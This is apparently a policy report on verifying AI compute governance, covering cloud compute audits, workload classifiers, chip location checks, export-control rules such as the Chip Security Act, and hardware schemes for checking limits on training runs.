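The provider's choice of 12 large customers also needs checking, because several small customers may belong to the same owner. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits for this kind of problem. Twice a year, the provider would use its allocation logs, which record who had which servers and when, to calculate the total computing provided to each customer above a set size. It would compare each total with the customer's bills and report it to BIS, the US export control agency, or to an accredited auditor. These audits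 would be new, and they would matter most if BIS limited how much computing foreign cloud companies may provide to certain customers.

Suppose a provider reports 19.2 million accelerator-hours for one customer over half a year. The tester goes through the allocation logs and finds this:

| Account | Accelerators and time | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's main account | 8,000 for 100 days | 19.2 million |
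| Account of a subsidiary | 4,000 for 60 days | 5.8 million |
| Free trial | 1,000 for 30 days | 0.7 million |
| Total | | 25.7 million |

If the chips peak at 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40% utilisation, the reported hours come to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the real total to 3.7 × 10^25. A customer with a limit of 3 × 10^25 would have exceeded it, but the provider's report would have shown them under it. The free trial would not have appeared on the bills.

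Logs and bills both come from the provider's own software, so the tester also needs a figure from outside it, such as the number of installed accelerators. A cluster of 20,000 has 87.4 million accelerator-hours in 182 days. If the logs show 80 million for customers, 4 million idle and 1.4 million under repair, 2 million are missing. That equals about 460 accelerators running for the whole period, enough to hide an unlisted customer. The tester can also compare the hours logged as idle with power readings, since a busy accelerator draws several times as much power as an idle one.

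Setting the warnings in Egan and Heim's proposal requires a similar calculation. At 40% utilisation, the same chips reach 10^26 FLOP after about 69 million chip-hours. A warning at three quarters of that, 52 million, would come too late for a customer who achieves 60% utilisation and reaches the threshold after 46 million. With 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the same customer would need only 23 million. A provider that can see neither the utilisation nor the number format would have to set its warning at about a third of the expected hours, and most of its warnings would then concern customers still well below the threshold.

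### Trying the classifier on known jobs

The total computing a customer uses doesn't show whether it trained one large model, trained several small ones or answered requests from the public. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask the customer, then compare the answer with the job's pattern of computing and network use. They expect the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. A provider would collect examples of known jobs on each type of cluster it rents out, use them to set thresholds or train a classifier, and have staff follow up doubtful cases.

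The usual evidence that this can work is the 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for detecting AI training, but that figure measures how well a classifier could tell types of neural network apart. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used data from an MIT supercomputer whose GPU section had 224 servers with two older NVIDIA chips each. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team ran 3,430 jobs and labelled each with the type of neural network involved. The jobs covered ten types in 26 variants, and all of them were AI training. The classifier never had to tell training from inference, or AI from a climate simulation, so Ansari overstates the result.

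Weiss and colleagues used seven measurements from each GPU, including its activity, memory use, temperature and power, but no network traffic. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows, calculated the average or the variation within each window, and gave the results to three standard types of classifier. The best classifiers reached at least 95%. Those that used only one continuous stretch of each recording reached at most 90%.

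The result probably looks better than it would be in practice, partly because the method uses the complete recording, so a provider would get the answer only after the job had ended. Using similar classifiers, Tang and colleagues had reached 93% with a single minute from the middle of the job, but only 83% with the first minute. They suspect that many jobs begin the same way, by loading data.

The other problem is that Weiss and colleagues apparently split the data into training and test sets by recording, not by job. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings because many jobs used several GPUs. GPUs in the same job often do nearly identical work, so the training set may have contained near copies of recordings in the test set. The classifier may therefore be less accurate on a real customer's new job, for which the training set would contain no such copies.

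Heim and colleagues add that the jobs used unusually uniform software and few types of hardware. Nobody in these experiments tried to disguise a job either.

Even a classifier that really was 95% accurate would create a lot of work. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs a year, 10 of which customers should have reported, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It finds nine or ten of the 10 but also flags about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flag in six is correct. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads straight to a report to the government.

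A tester can measure the error rates with jobs whose nature is known in advance (the selection is illustrative):

| Known job | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Training a language model | Training |
| Answering requests with a finished model | Inference |
| Reinforcement learning, which partly resembles inference | Training |
| Simulating molecules | Not AI |
| Training with random pauses and dummy internet traffic | Training |
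| Answering requests at constant full load | Inference |

The jobs must not come from the data the provider used to train its classifier, and the tester should report errors separately for each kind of job. If the classifier makes no mistakes in 60 runs of one kind, its error rate for that kind is probably below 5%. Running each of the six jobs 60 times, for one hour on 1,000 accelerators, takes 360,000 accelerator-hours, which is 18 hours on the whole rented cluster of 20,000. If each run used all 20,000 accelerators, the test would take 15 days, so a full-scale test of this kind is hardly realistic.

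The disguised jobs matter most. Heim and colleagues argue that a disguise wastes computing, and that the waste may be too expensive in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Whether it is too expensive depends on how much the disguise slows the run. A disguise that adds 5% to the cost of a $50 million run costs $2.5 million, which a developer might willingly pay to avoid detection. The tester should therefore record how much each successful disguise slowed the job.

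### Cutting off a customer

Providers already suspend accounts when customers don't pay, so Heim and colleagues consider this kind of enforcement highly feasible. A provider can also take less severe steps, such as pausing a job or reducing the number of accelerators. Blocking a particular model is not currently feasible, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data.

To test a suspension, the tester opens three accounts for one invented customer, starts a job on each, and sends the provider an order to suspend the customer. The pass marks here are illustrative. The provider must stop all three jobs within an hour, refuse to open a fourth account for the same owner, and keep other customers' jobs running. When the tester withdraws the order, the suspended jobs should resume from their last checkpoints. The tester should also send an order from someone without the authority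 to issue it. The provider must reject that order, because otherwise an attacker could use a forged one to stop a competitor's training run.

A suspension order affects only one provider. A customer who has kept a copy of the latest checkpoint can continue training with another provider, unless the other providers know about the order.

### US rules on cloud customers and remote access

The United States has come close to requiring such checks. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. In early 2024 the department proposed a rule under which American providers and their foreign resellers would verify the identity of all their foreign customers and the owners behind them. The government could have required providers to restrict foreign accounts, but only in response to malicious cyber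 activity. Heim and colleagues point out that this gave the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later, and that the rule didn't cover American customers.

| Measure | What it means for cloud providers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Report foreign customers' training runs above 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
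| Commerce Department's KYC rule (2024) | Verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Proposed, with no sign of a final rule |
| BIS policy statement (May 2025) | Americans may need a licence to help train models if they know the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies based in countries under a US arms embargo | In effect |
| Conditions on chip export licences | BIS can restrict how the buyer rents out the chips | Available to BIS |
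| Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced chips | Before Congress in July 2026 |

The last three measures deal with a gap in the export controls. A company barred from buying an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, the export regulations did not directly cover cloud access. A provider can break the rule in the BIS statement only if it knows what the customer is doing, so it has a reason not to ask. A duty to run KYC checks would require it to ask.

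Some companies are preparing for stricter rules. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a framework in February 2026 that is meant to show how customers use American chips in its data centers.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have reasons to object to this record keeping. A competitor can learn a good deal about a customer's next model from the size and length of a training run. Foreign customers may also fear surveillance by the provider's government. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

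They reply that the scheme concerns a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more than companies. Providers could keep the details to themselves and report a customer only on reasonable suspicion. This answer is decent for training but weaker for inference. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual inference requests directly affects the privacy of the people who make them. The Commerce Department's proposal went further than Heim and colleagues' scheme, since it covered every foreign customer, however small.

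Confidential computing could eventually let a customer prove that it stayed below a limit, or did not use a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated these techniques in ordinary use. For now, a tester can reduce the risk of exposing customers' information by examining the logs on the provider's premises and taking away only totals.

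### Splitting the work between providers

A customer can also split its work among several providers to stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues argue that this is difficult because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the amount used to train today's models, the developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers with huge clusters, and there are few of those.

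The argument works for a model far above the threshold, but not for one slightly above it. Suppose a developer rents 25,000 accelerators from each of three providers in turn, for 40 days each. At 40% utilisation, each provider counts about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the total is 1.04 × 10^26, just over the American states' threshold of 10^26. The developer only has to copy a checkpoint from each cluster to the next, without connecting the clusters.

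Heim and colleagues propose a better check for this case, watching the rate of computation as well as the total. At this rate the customer would reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days, so each provider could ask what the customer plans to do after day 40. A customer who rents smaller clusters from more providers at once would still escape notice, although training across them would be slower.

A more complete remedy is for providers to exchange information. American banks already share signs of money laundering with legal protection for doing so, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for computing. Such a system could not reveal customers' plans to competitors or break antitrust law. To test it, several providers could each open an account for the same invented customer under slightly different names, then check whether anyone adds up the computing hours across the accounts.

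Some customers would move to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the one that coordinates the fight against money laundering, or a rule that only countries with similar checks may buy the best chips. They concede that the second option could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chips.

### Developers who own their data centers

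A developer that runs its own clusters has no outside provider to check it. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and other leading developers have close financial ties with the companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues write that in these cases developer and provider both gain from fast progress and have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

They would apply the same duties to computing that a company uses itself, so that nobody could avoid the rules by calling the work internal. To check the records that companies must keep, they suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections by the regulator and licences for large compute providers, perhaps with access to the newest chips as a condition.

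Inspections are probably the most useful of these, because the tests in this section don't require a separate cloud company. An inspector can compare installed accelerators with allocation logs in a developer's own cluster as well as in a rented one. But in the developer's own cluster the inspector has no independent bill, so the count of installed accelerators and the electricity company's meter readings matter much more.

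## Checking where the chips are

An inspector can't count the accelerators in a data center if they have been moved elsewhere. US export controls have the same problem on a larger scale. After BIS licenses a sale to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, it needs to know that the chips stay in Malaysia. Ansari points out that the controls assume someone can check on the chips after the sale and notice if they are moved on through a third country, but provide no way to do either.

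Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes researcher Erich Grunewald on how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Since the original sale can look normal, someone has to keep checking on the chips afterwards.

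Avellar and Grunewald describe several methods that could be ready within about a year. They range in intrusiveness from reading the paperwork to visiting the site.

### Tracing the documents

To trace documents, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through its records. The auditor first checks that the parties, quantities and destinations agree across the export licence, purchase order, invoice, export filing and the buyer's statement of intended use. The auditor then compares these with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receipts. The exporter's staff, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an accredited outside auditor could do this, although no accreditation system exists yet.

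If the licence, invoice and waybill all list 2,000 chips but the warehouse recorded only 1,600, the exporter has to explain the other 400. The auditor won't find this discrepancy if someone forged the warehouse receipt to match the other documents.

Document tracing also tends to stop at the first resale. NVIDIA and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. An American seller is not liable for what a reseller does unless the seller knew of the plan, and BIS can rarely obtain a foreign reseller's records without help from the reseller's government. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate document tracing as a weak method, useful mainly for confirming that American companies don't sell directly to prohibited customers.

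### Measuring the signal delay

The next method needs no access to the building either, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective. A "landmark server", a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

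maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

If a chip takes ten milliseconds to answer a server, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, that range includes the whole Malay Peninsula south of Thailand and much of Sumatra. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there, but the response time doesn't show which country it is in. A second server in Kuala Lumpur can narrow down the location. If the chip answers that server within two milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, which excludes Singapore but still includes part of the Indonesian coast.

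A slow answer is much less informative. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to answer because the network is congested or the traffic takes a detour, and an owner can add delay on purpose. A standard should therefore accept a short delay as proof that the chip is nearby, but treat a long delay as inconclusive and require another check.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten the delay with private fibre lines, which would fool a verifier that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. If a round trip to a site 500 kilometres away normally takes ten milliseconds, a chip on a direct line could answer as quickly from twice as far. No line can exceed the physical limit on signal speed, but that limit depends on the medium. Radio links and hollow fibres carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious standard would put the maximum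 distance for a ten-millisecond round trip at 1,500 kilometres.

A testing standard would have to settle several other details (the figures are illustrative):

- Server placement: the circle must not cross into a prohibited country. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within 1.4 milliseconds. At least two organisations should run the servers, because anyone who controls a server can falsify its measurements.
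- Repetitions: the server measures 100 times over a day and uses the shortest valid time, since congestion can only add delay.
- Signing time: if the chip needs five milliseconds to sign, the maximum distance grows by 500 kilometres. The verifier can subtract that time only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.
- Device keys: a smuggler with a copy of a chip's secret key could let a computer near the server answer for a chip in another country, so testers should try to extract the key.
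- Error rates: testers place chips at known sites, some of them outside the permitted area on the fastest available line, and count the wrong verdicts. If 0.1% of correctly placed chips fail each day, a cluster of 20,000 produces 20 false alarms a day.
- Silence: the standard sets the number of days a chip may go without answering. Chips in a crate or warehouse can't answer at all, and a smuggler has no reason to connect a stolen one.

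The chipmaker would have to update the firmware and set up the servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little for a company of NVIDIA's size. BIS would then ask exporters or owners to start the checks.

### From the H100 prototype to NVIDIA's software

A rudimentary version of the method already works on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. NVIDIA has since built its own version. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays a Reuters report that the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay with NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as a computer can be located by its internet address. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country. But a determined smuggler can disguise an internet address, and the comparison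 is little evidence of how well the software would cope with deception.

NVIDIA describes the product, Fleet Intelligence, as a free monitoring service for people who run large numbers of GPUs. A small program on each server sends data about the chips to NVIDIA's cloud, and the service checks every day that the chips' firmware is genuine and unaltered. The program's source code is public, so owners can see what it collects. But attestation, which gives a signed proof of a chip's identity, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the service can't attest many of the chips that smugglers have already traded.

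Customers could originally choose whether to install NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced it would require the software at specialised GPU clouds outside the United States. NVIDIA also says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

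The software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs so far. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which puts the monitored share at about 0.5%, though most of the rest are not exported NVIDIA chips in risky places. It matters more whether anyone compares the chips on the dashboard with the chips NVIDIA delivered, because a smuggled chip will be missing from the dashboard. NVIDIA sells the chips whose location it verifies, which is a good reason for somebody else to run some of the landmark servers.

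### Inspecting by video

Video lets an auditor inspect a data center remotely. In one version, fixed cameras film the racks continuously. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, and it stamps its images with the time and place. Each is also in view of another camera, so that any tampering is recorded. In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the building as the auditor directs. The auditor, who receives the inventory and rack map in advance, asks to see particular racks and serial numbers and compares them with the records.

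BIS or an accredited auditor would conduct these inspections. Avellar and Grunewald give no price but expect them to cost less than visits, and rate both versions as moderately effective. They worry most that AI could generate convincing live video of a data center. To make this harder, the auditor should control the encrypted connection and make unpredictable requests, such as to hold up a code or open a particular server.

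Even a genuine picture shows only the outside of the equipment. An auditor could connect it with the chips inside by combining video with attestation. The auditor picks a server, confirms that its chips respond to attestation requests, and has an employee unplug its network cable on camera. If the chips keep responding, they are somewhere else.

### Asking for chips back

An auditor could also demand to see the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. If a chip arrived late or not at all, or showed signs of tampering, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

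Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective and think owners could cope. In the study of 1,056 GPUs in Illinois, about 0.45% needed replacing each year, so data centers are used to swapping them. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. The diplomatic posts would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

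The deadline is weaker evidence than it looks. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a smuggler with good contacts could return a single chip within 48 hours. Requiring a well-known courier, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, makes this harder because the courier records where it collected the parcel. The owner might also send a different chip with the right label.

Taking out one chip may be more disruptive in newer clusters. In NVIDIA's rack design, four GPUs share a tray, so an owner may have to send the whole tray. A developer who protects valuable weights would also have to treat returned hardware as suspect and repeat the firmware and supply-chain tests before using it again.

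Selecting chips for random checks requires a list of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry in which BIS records each chip's serial number and owner and, ideally, later resales abroad. Auditors could also use it to compare reports from different companies and notice, for instance, when two claim the same chip. Foreign governments and resellers would have to cooperate, and some won't.

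Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include a registry of chip locations. A registry is easiest to start with new chips, because few factories make them. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. Knowing which company owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in.

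### How many chips to check

BIS cannot request or inspect every chip, so it has to rely on samples. If a share p of the chips is missing, the probability that n random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 299 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, much as in the firmware test on 300 accelerators. The total number of chips hardly affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample.

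| Share missing | Missing chips in a stock of 1 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

A sample of 299 would therefore probably reveal a loss as big as the largest shipments Grunewald describes. It is less likely to catch a small company that smuggles all its chips. If the total stock is 1 million chips and one company smuggles all 2,000 of its own, 299 checks have only a 45% chance of including one of them. A single check at that company would reveal the loss, so BIS should use some of its checks on suspicious owners instead of spreading them all evenly.

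The formula also assumes that every check on a missing chip reveals that it is missing. If owners fool the inspector half the time, the inspector needs 598 checks instead of 299.

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If 0.45% of chips are replaced each year and the registry is a year out of date, a sample of 299 would contain one or two that broke and went to a recycler. The owner should have to show a disposal record for each, because otherwise they could easily claim that a smuggled chip had broken.

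### Visiting the site, and the Super Micro replicas

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its export licence, inventory, rack map, delivery records and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and write a report on any discrepancies.

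Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve them for risky exports. They doubt that BIS, which is short of money and staff, would have enough even with the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget. Accredited auditors could take over some of the visits. Export filings are another weakness because they show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it should have now.

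Inspections can go wrong even when inspectors come in person. The 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges that replicas of smuggled servers were staged for an inspection, and that one of the three defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while it took place. The defendants include an executive and another senior employee.

An inspector who only compared stickers with a shipping list could be fooled, because anyone who has seen the list can print the serial numbers. A chip's secret key is much harder to copy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result by switching a chip on and having it attest to its identity. They also want inspectors to look for tampered labels and check visitors' names against a list sent in advance.

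The table compares the methods, and the last column applies the alleged trick to each of them.

| Method | Who performs it | Cost | Rating by Avellar and Grunewald | Could replicas pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Exporter, auditor or BIS | No estimate | Low | Yes, if the paperwork is in order |
| Signal delay | Chipmaker provides the servers, exporter or owner starts the check | Under $1 million, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | High | No, they can't sign an answer |
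| Video | Auditor or BIS | Less than a visit | Medium | Yes, if the auditor only reads labels |
| Return request | Auditor or BIS chooses, owner ships | Shipping, storage and trained staff | High | Only if staff don't test the chip |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High, mostly labour | High | Yes, if inspectors only read labels |

It makes sense to combine continuous measurements of delay, occasional video inspections, and visits to sites where something looks wrong, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. They also note that inspectors of declared nuclear sites missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Inspectors visiting known data centers could miss a hidden one in the same way.

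### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check for advanced chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* explains that exporters would also have to report diverted chips or tampering to BIS.

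By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the responsible lawmakers agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Supporters argue that chips keep reaching China after legal sales and that the technology to trace them exists. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could trace the chips. He said they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not comment.

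The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. NVIDIA has also called the known smuggling insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. The company now requires its own customers to use location software, so it is hard to argue that locating chips is impossible. The objection that the requirements are untested is fairer, because nobody has published error rates for the software against determined smugglers.

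NVIDIA's security argument is mostly about kill switches and backdoors rather than location checks. The company says they would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Infobae notes that the bill would only reveal where chips are and not let anyone switch them off. A location check still adds a function that answers messages from outside, so someone should test it for security flaws.

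According to Infobae, the bill would accept site inspections or sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department accepted a signed inventory list, a company could comply by submitting the kind of evidence that the replicas in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to support. To prevent this, the department would have to require proof from working chips.

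### The end of the validated data center program

For two years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had a program for data centers it trusted. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the program in October 2024 to encourage "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. An approved data center abroad could receive chips more quickly. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS details of their customers, security and compliance procedures, and that the host country had to promise to keep the technology safe. Avellar and Grunewald write that approved sites also had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

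BIS has now abolished the program. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 removed the authorisation and introduced new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

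The inventory logs were probably the most useful part of the program for inspectors, because they showed what should be in the building at the time of a visit. BIS could make similar logs a condition of individual licences. Some sellers would welcome a clear way to earn approval. An American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules add compliance work for honest buyers, but it would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped them get their chips.

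The new rule also applies when a company in China rents chips that stay in Malaysia, which no location check can detect. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data center will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers counts as 16,000 units, so the limit is 750 of these chips, less than 4% of the rented cluster of 20,000. BIS has to rely on the data center's customer files and allocation logs to find out who is using the chips. If the data center refuses to give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knew.

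## Checking that limits on training are kept

Checking that an owner of AI chips is obeying a limit on training requires evidence of what the chips are computing. A location check can confirm that 20,000 accelerators are in the right building, but it doesn't provide that evidence. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect it, but most exist only as designs.

### From reports to treaties

The mildest kind of rule requires developers to report training runs above a certain size, as the EU already does. Under a licensing system, developers would need permission before starting such a run. A cap would forbid runs above a set size, and states could agree to impose the same cap and inspect each other.

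Stricter rules are harder to check. Inspectors can verify a report by confirming one number, but to verify a cap they have to show that nobody carried out a training run above the cap anywhere, including at sites they don't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four of them specify limits: those by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

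| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The limits differ by a factor of 1,000. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the first two proposals would have forbidden it. The rented cluster of 20,000 accelerators has a peak rate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, twice what Miotti and colleagues would allow.

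In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems are used to build better ones. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world currently lacks such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. An earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. It had over 50,000 signatories, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

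Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the employees turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Each company would want evidence that the others had slowed down too, and rival states would want the same evidence about each other.

### Shavit's logged snapshots

Much of the later work goes back to a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. In Ansari's summary, it works roughly like this:

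1. During training, firmware on the chip regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and calculates its fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot.
2. The chip stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs.
4. The owner explains the logged fingerprints with a "training transcript", a record of how the training went.
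5. Inspectors check the transcript on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, for example by repeating the training between two snapshots.

If the results match, inspectors have good evidence that the declared training produced these weights, and can work out how much computing it took. They choose the chips at random to catch undeclared runs. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and secretly uses 25,000 of them, which can reach 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days. A random check of 119 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 25,000. If the state uses only 2,500 chips for four months, inspectors need to check about 1,200 for the same chance. The logs also have to go back to the previous inspection, or the state could train undetected between visits.

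The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the model, but repeating the training exposes its weights, data and code to the neutral cluster, so both states would have to trust it with some of their most valuable secrets.

Before a rival state could rely on the scheme, a testing standard would need a way to certify that the owner can't make the firmware skip a snapshot, and a limit on how much the repeated training may differ from the original. Testers could mix forged transcripts with honest ones and count how many forgeries pass. Nobody has yet proved a protocol of this kind secure, and Shavit left that to future work.

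### Metering and licensing on the chip

The operation counters in today's chips are too easy to manipulate for a treaty to rely on. A design by James Petrie would build thousands of small security blocks into each new chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs a permit for that number. After checking the signature, the block adds the permitted amount to its allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disrupts its circuitry and the chip becomes useless.

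Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 are enough if the block must also resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

A meter like this can prove that a chip stayed within its allowance, but not that a training run stayed below a cap. That would also require checking which chips worked together. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. If the authority allows each chip that much for ordinary work, 25,000 chips have a combined allowance of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 32 forbidden runs of 10^25 FLOP.

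The inspector learns little from the meter except how quickly each chip uses up its allowance. To certify the meter, both states would need to take finished chips at random from the production line, attack them physically and cut some open. An attack that works on one chip would matter less than one that works cheaply on thousands.

### Guarantee processors

Petrie and several colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The design puts a second processor, the "guarantee processor", next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It works in four steps:

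1. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
2. It counts operations and records fingerprints of the training data.
3. It encrypts and signs what leaves the chip. The records of several chips can then be combined without counting any work twice.
4. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip.

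The guarantee processor could prove how much computing went into one particular model, which the simple meter can't. It could also support claims that a developer did not do something, such as use certain data. The inspector would receive only the signed claim, not the weights or the data.

Any flaw in this one processor would be serious because so much depends on it. Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs that both sides can examine, and are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much the constant checking would slow the AI chip, so a standard would have to require tests of the slowdown as well as the strength of the enclosure.

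An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Two rival states may find this the hardest part of the design to certify.

### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

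Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a gateway that contains no processor both sides have to trust. They designed it mainly for clusters that answer customers' requests:

1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway, normally after the operator has removed the internet encryption.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide messages. It overwrites freely chosen fields in the packets' headers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can control them.
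3. A processor calculates a fingerprint of each group of packets and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the full data.
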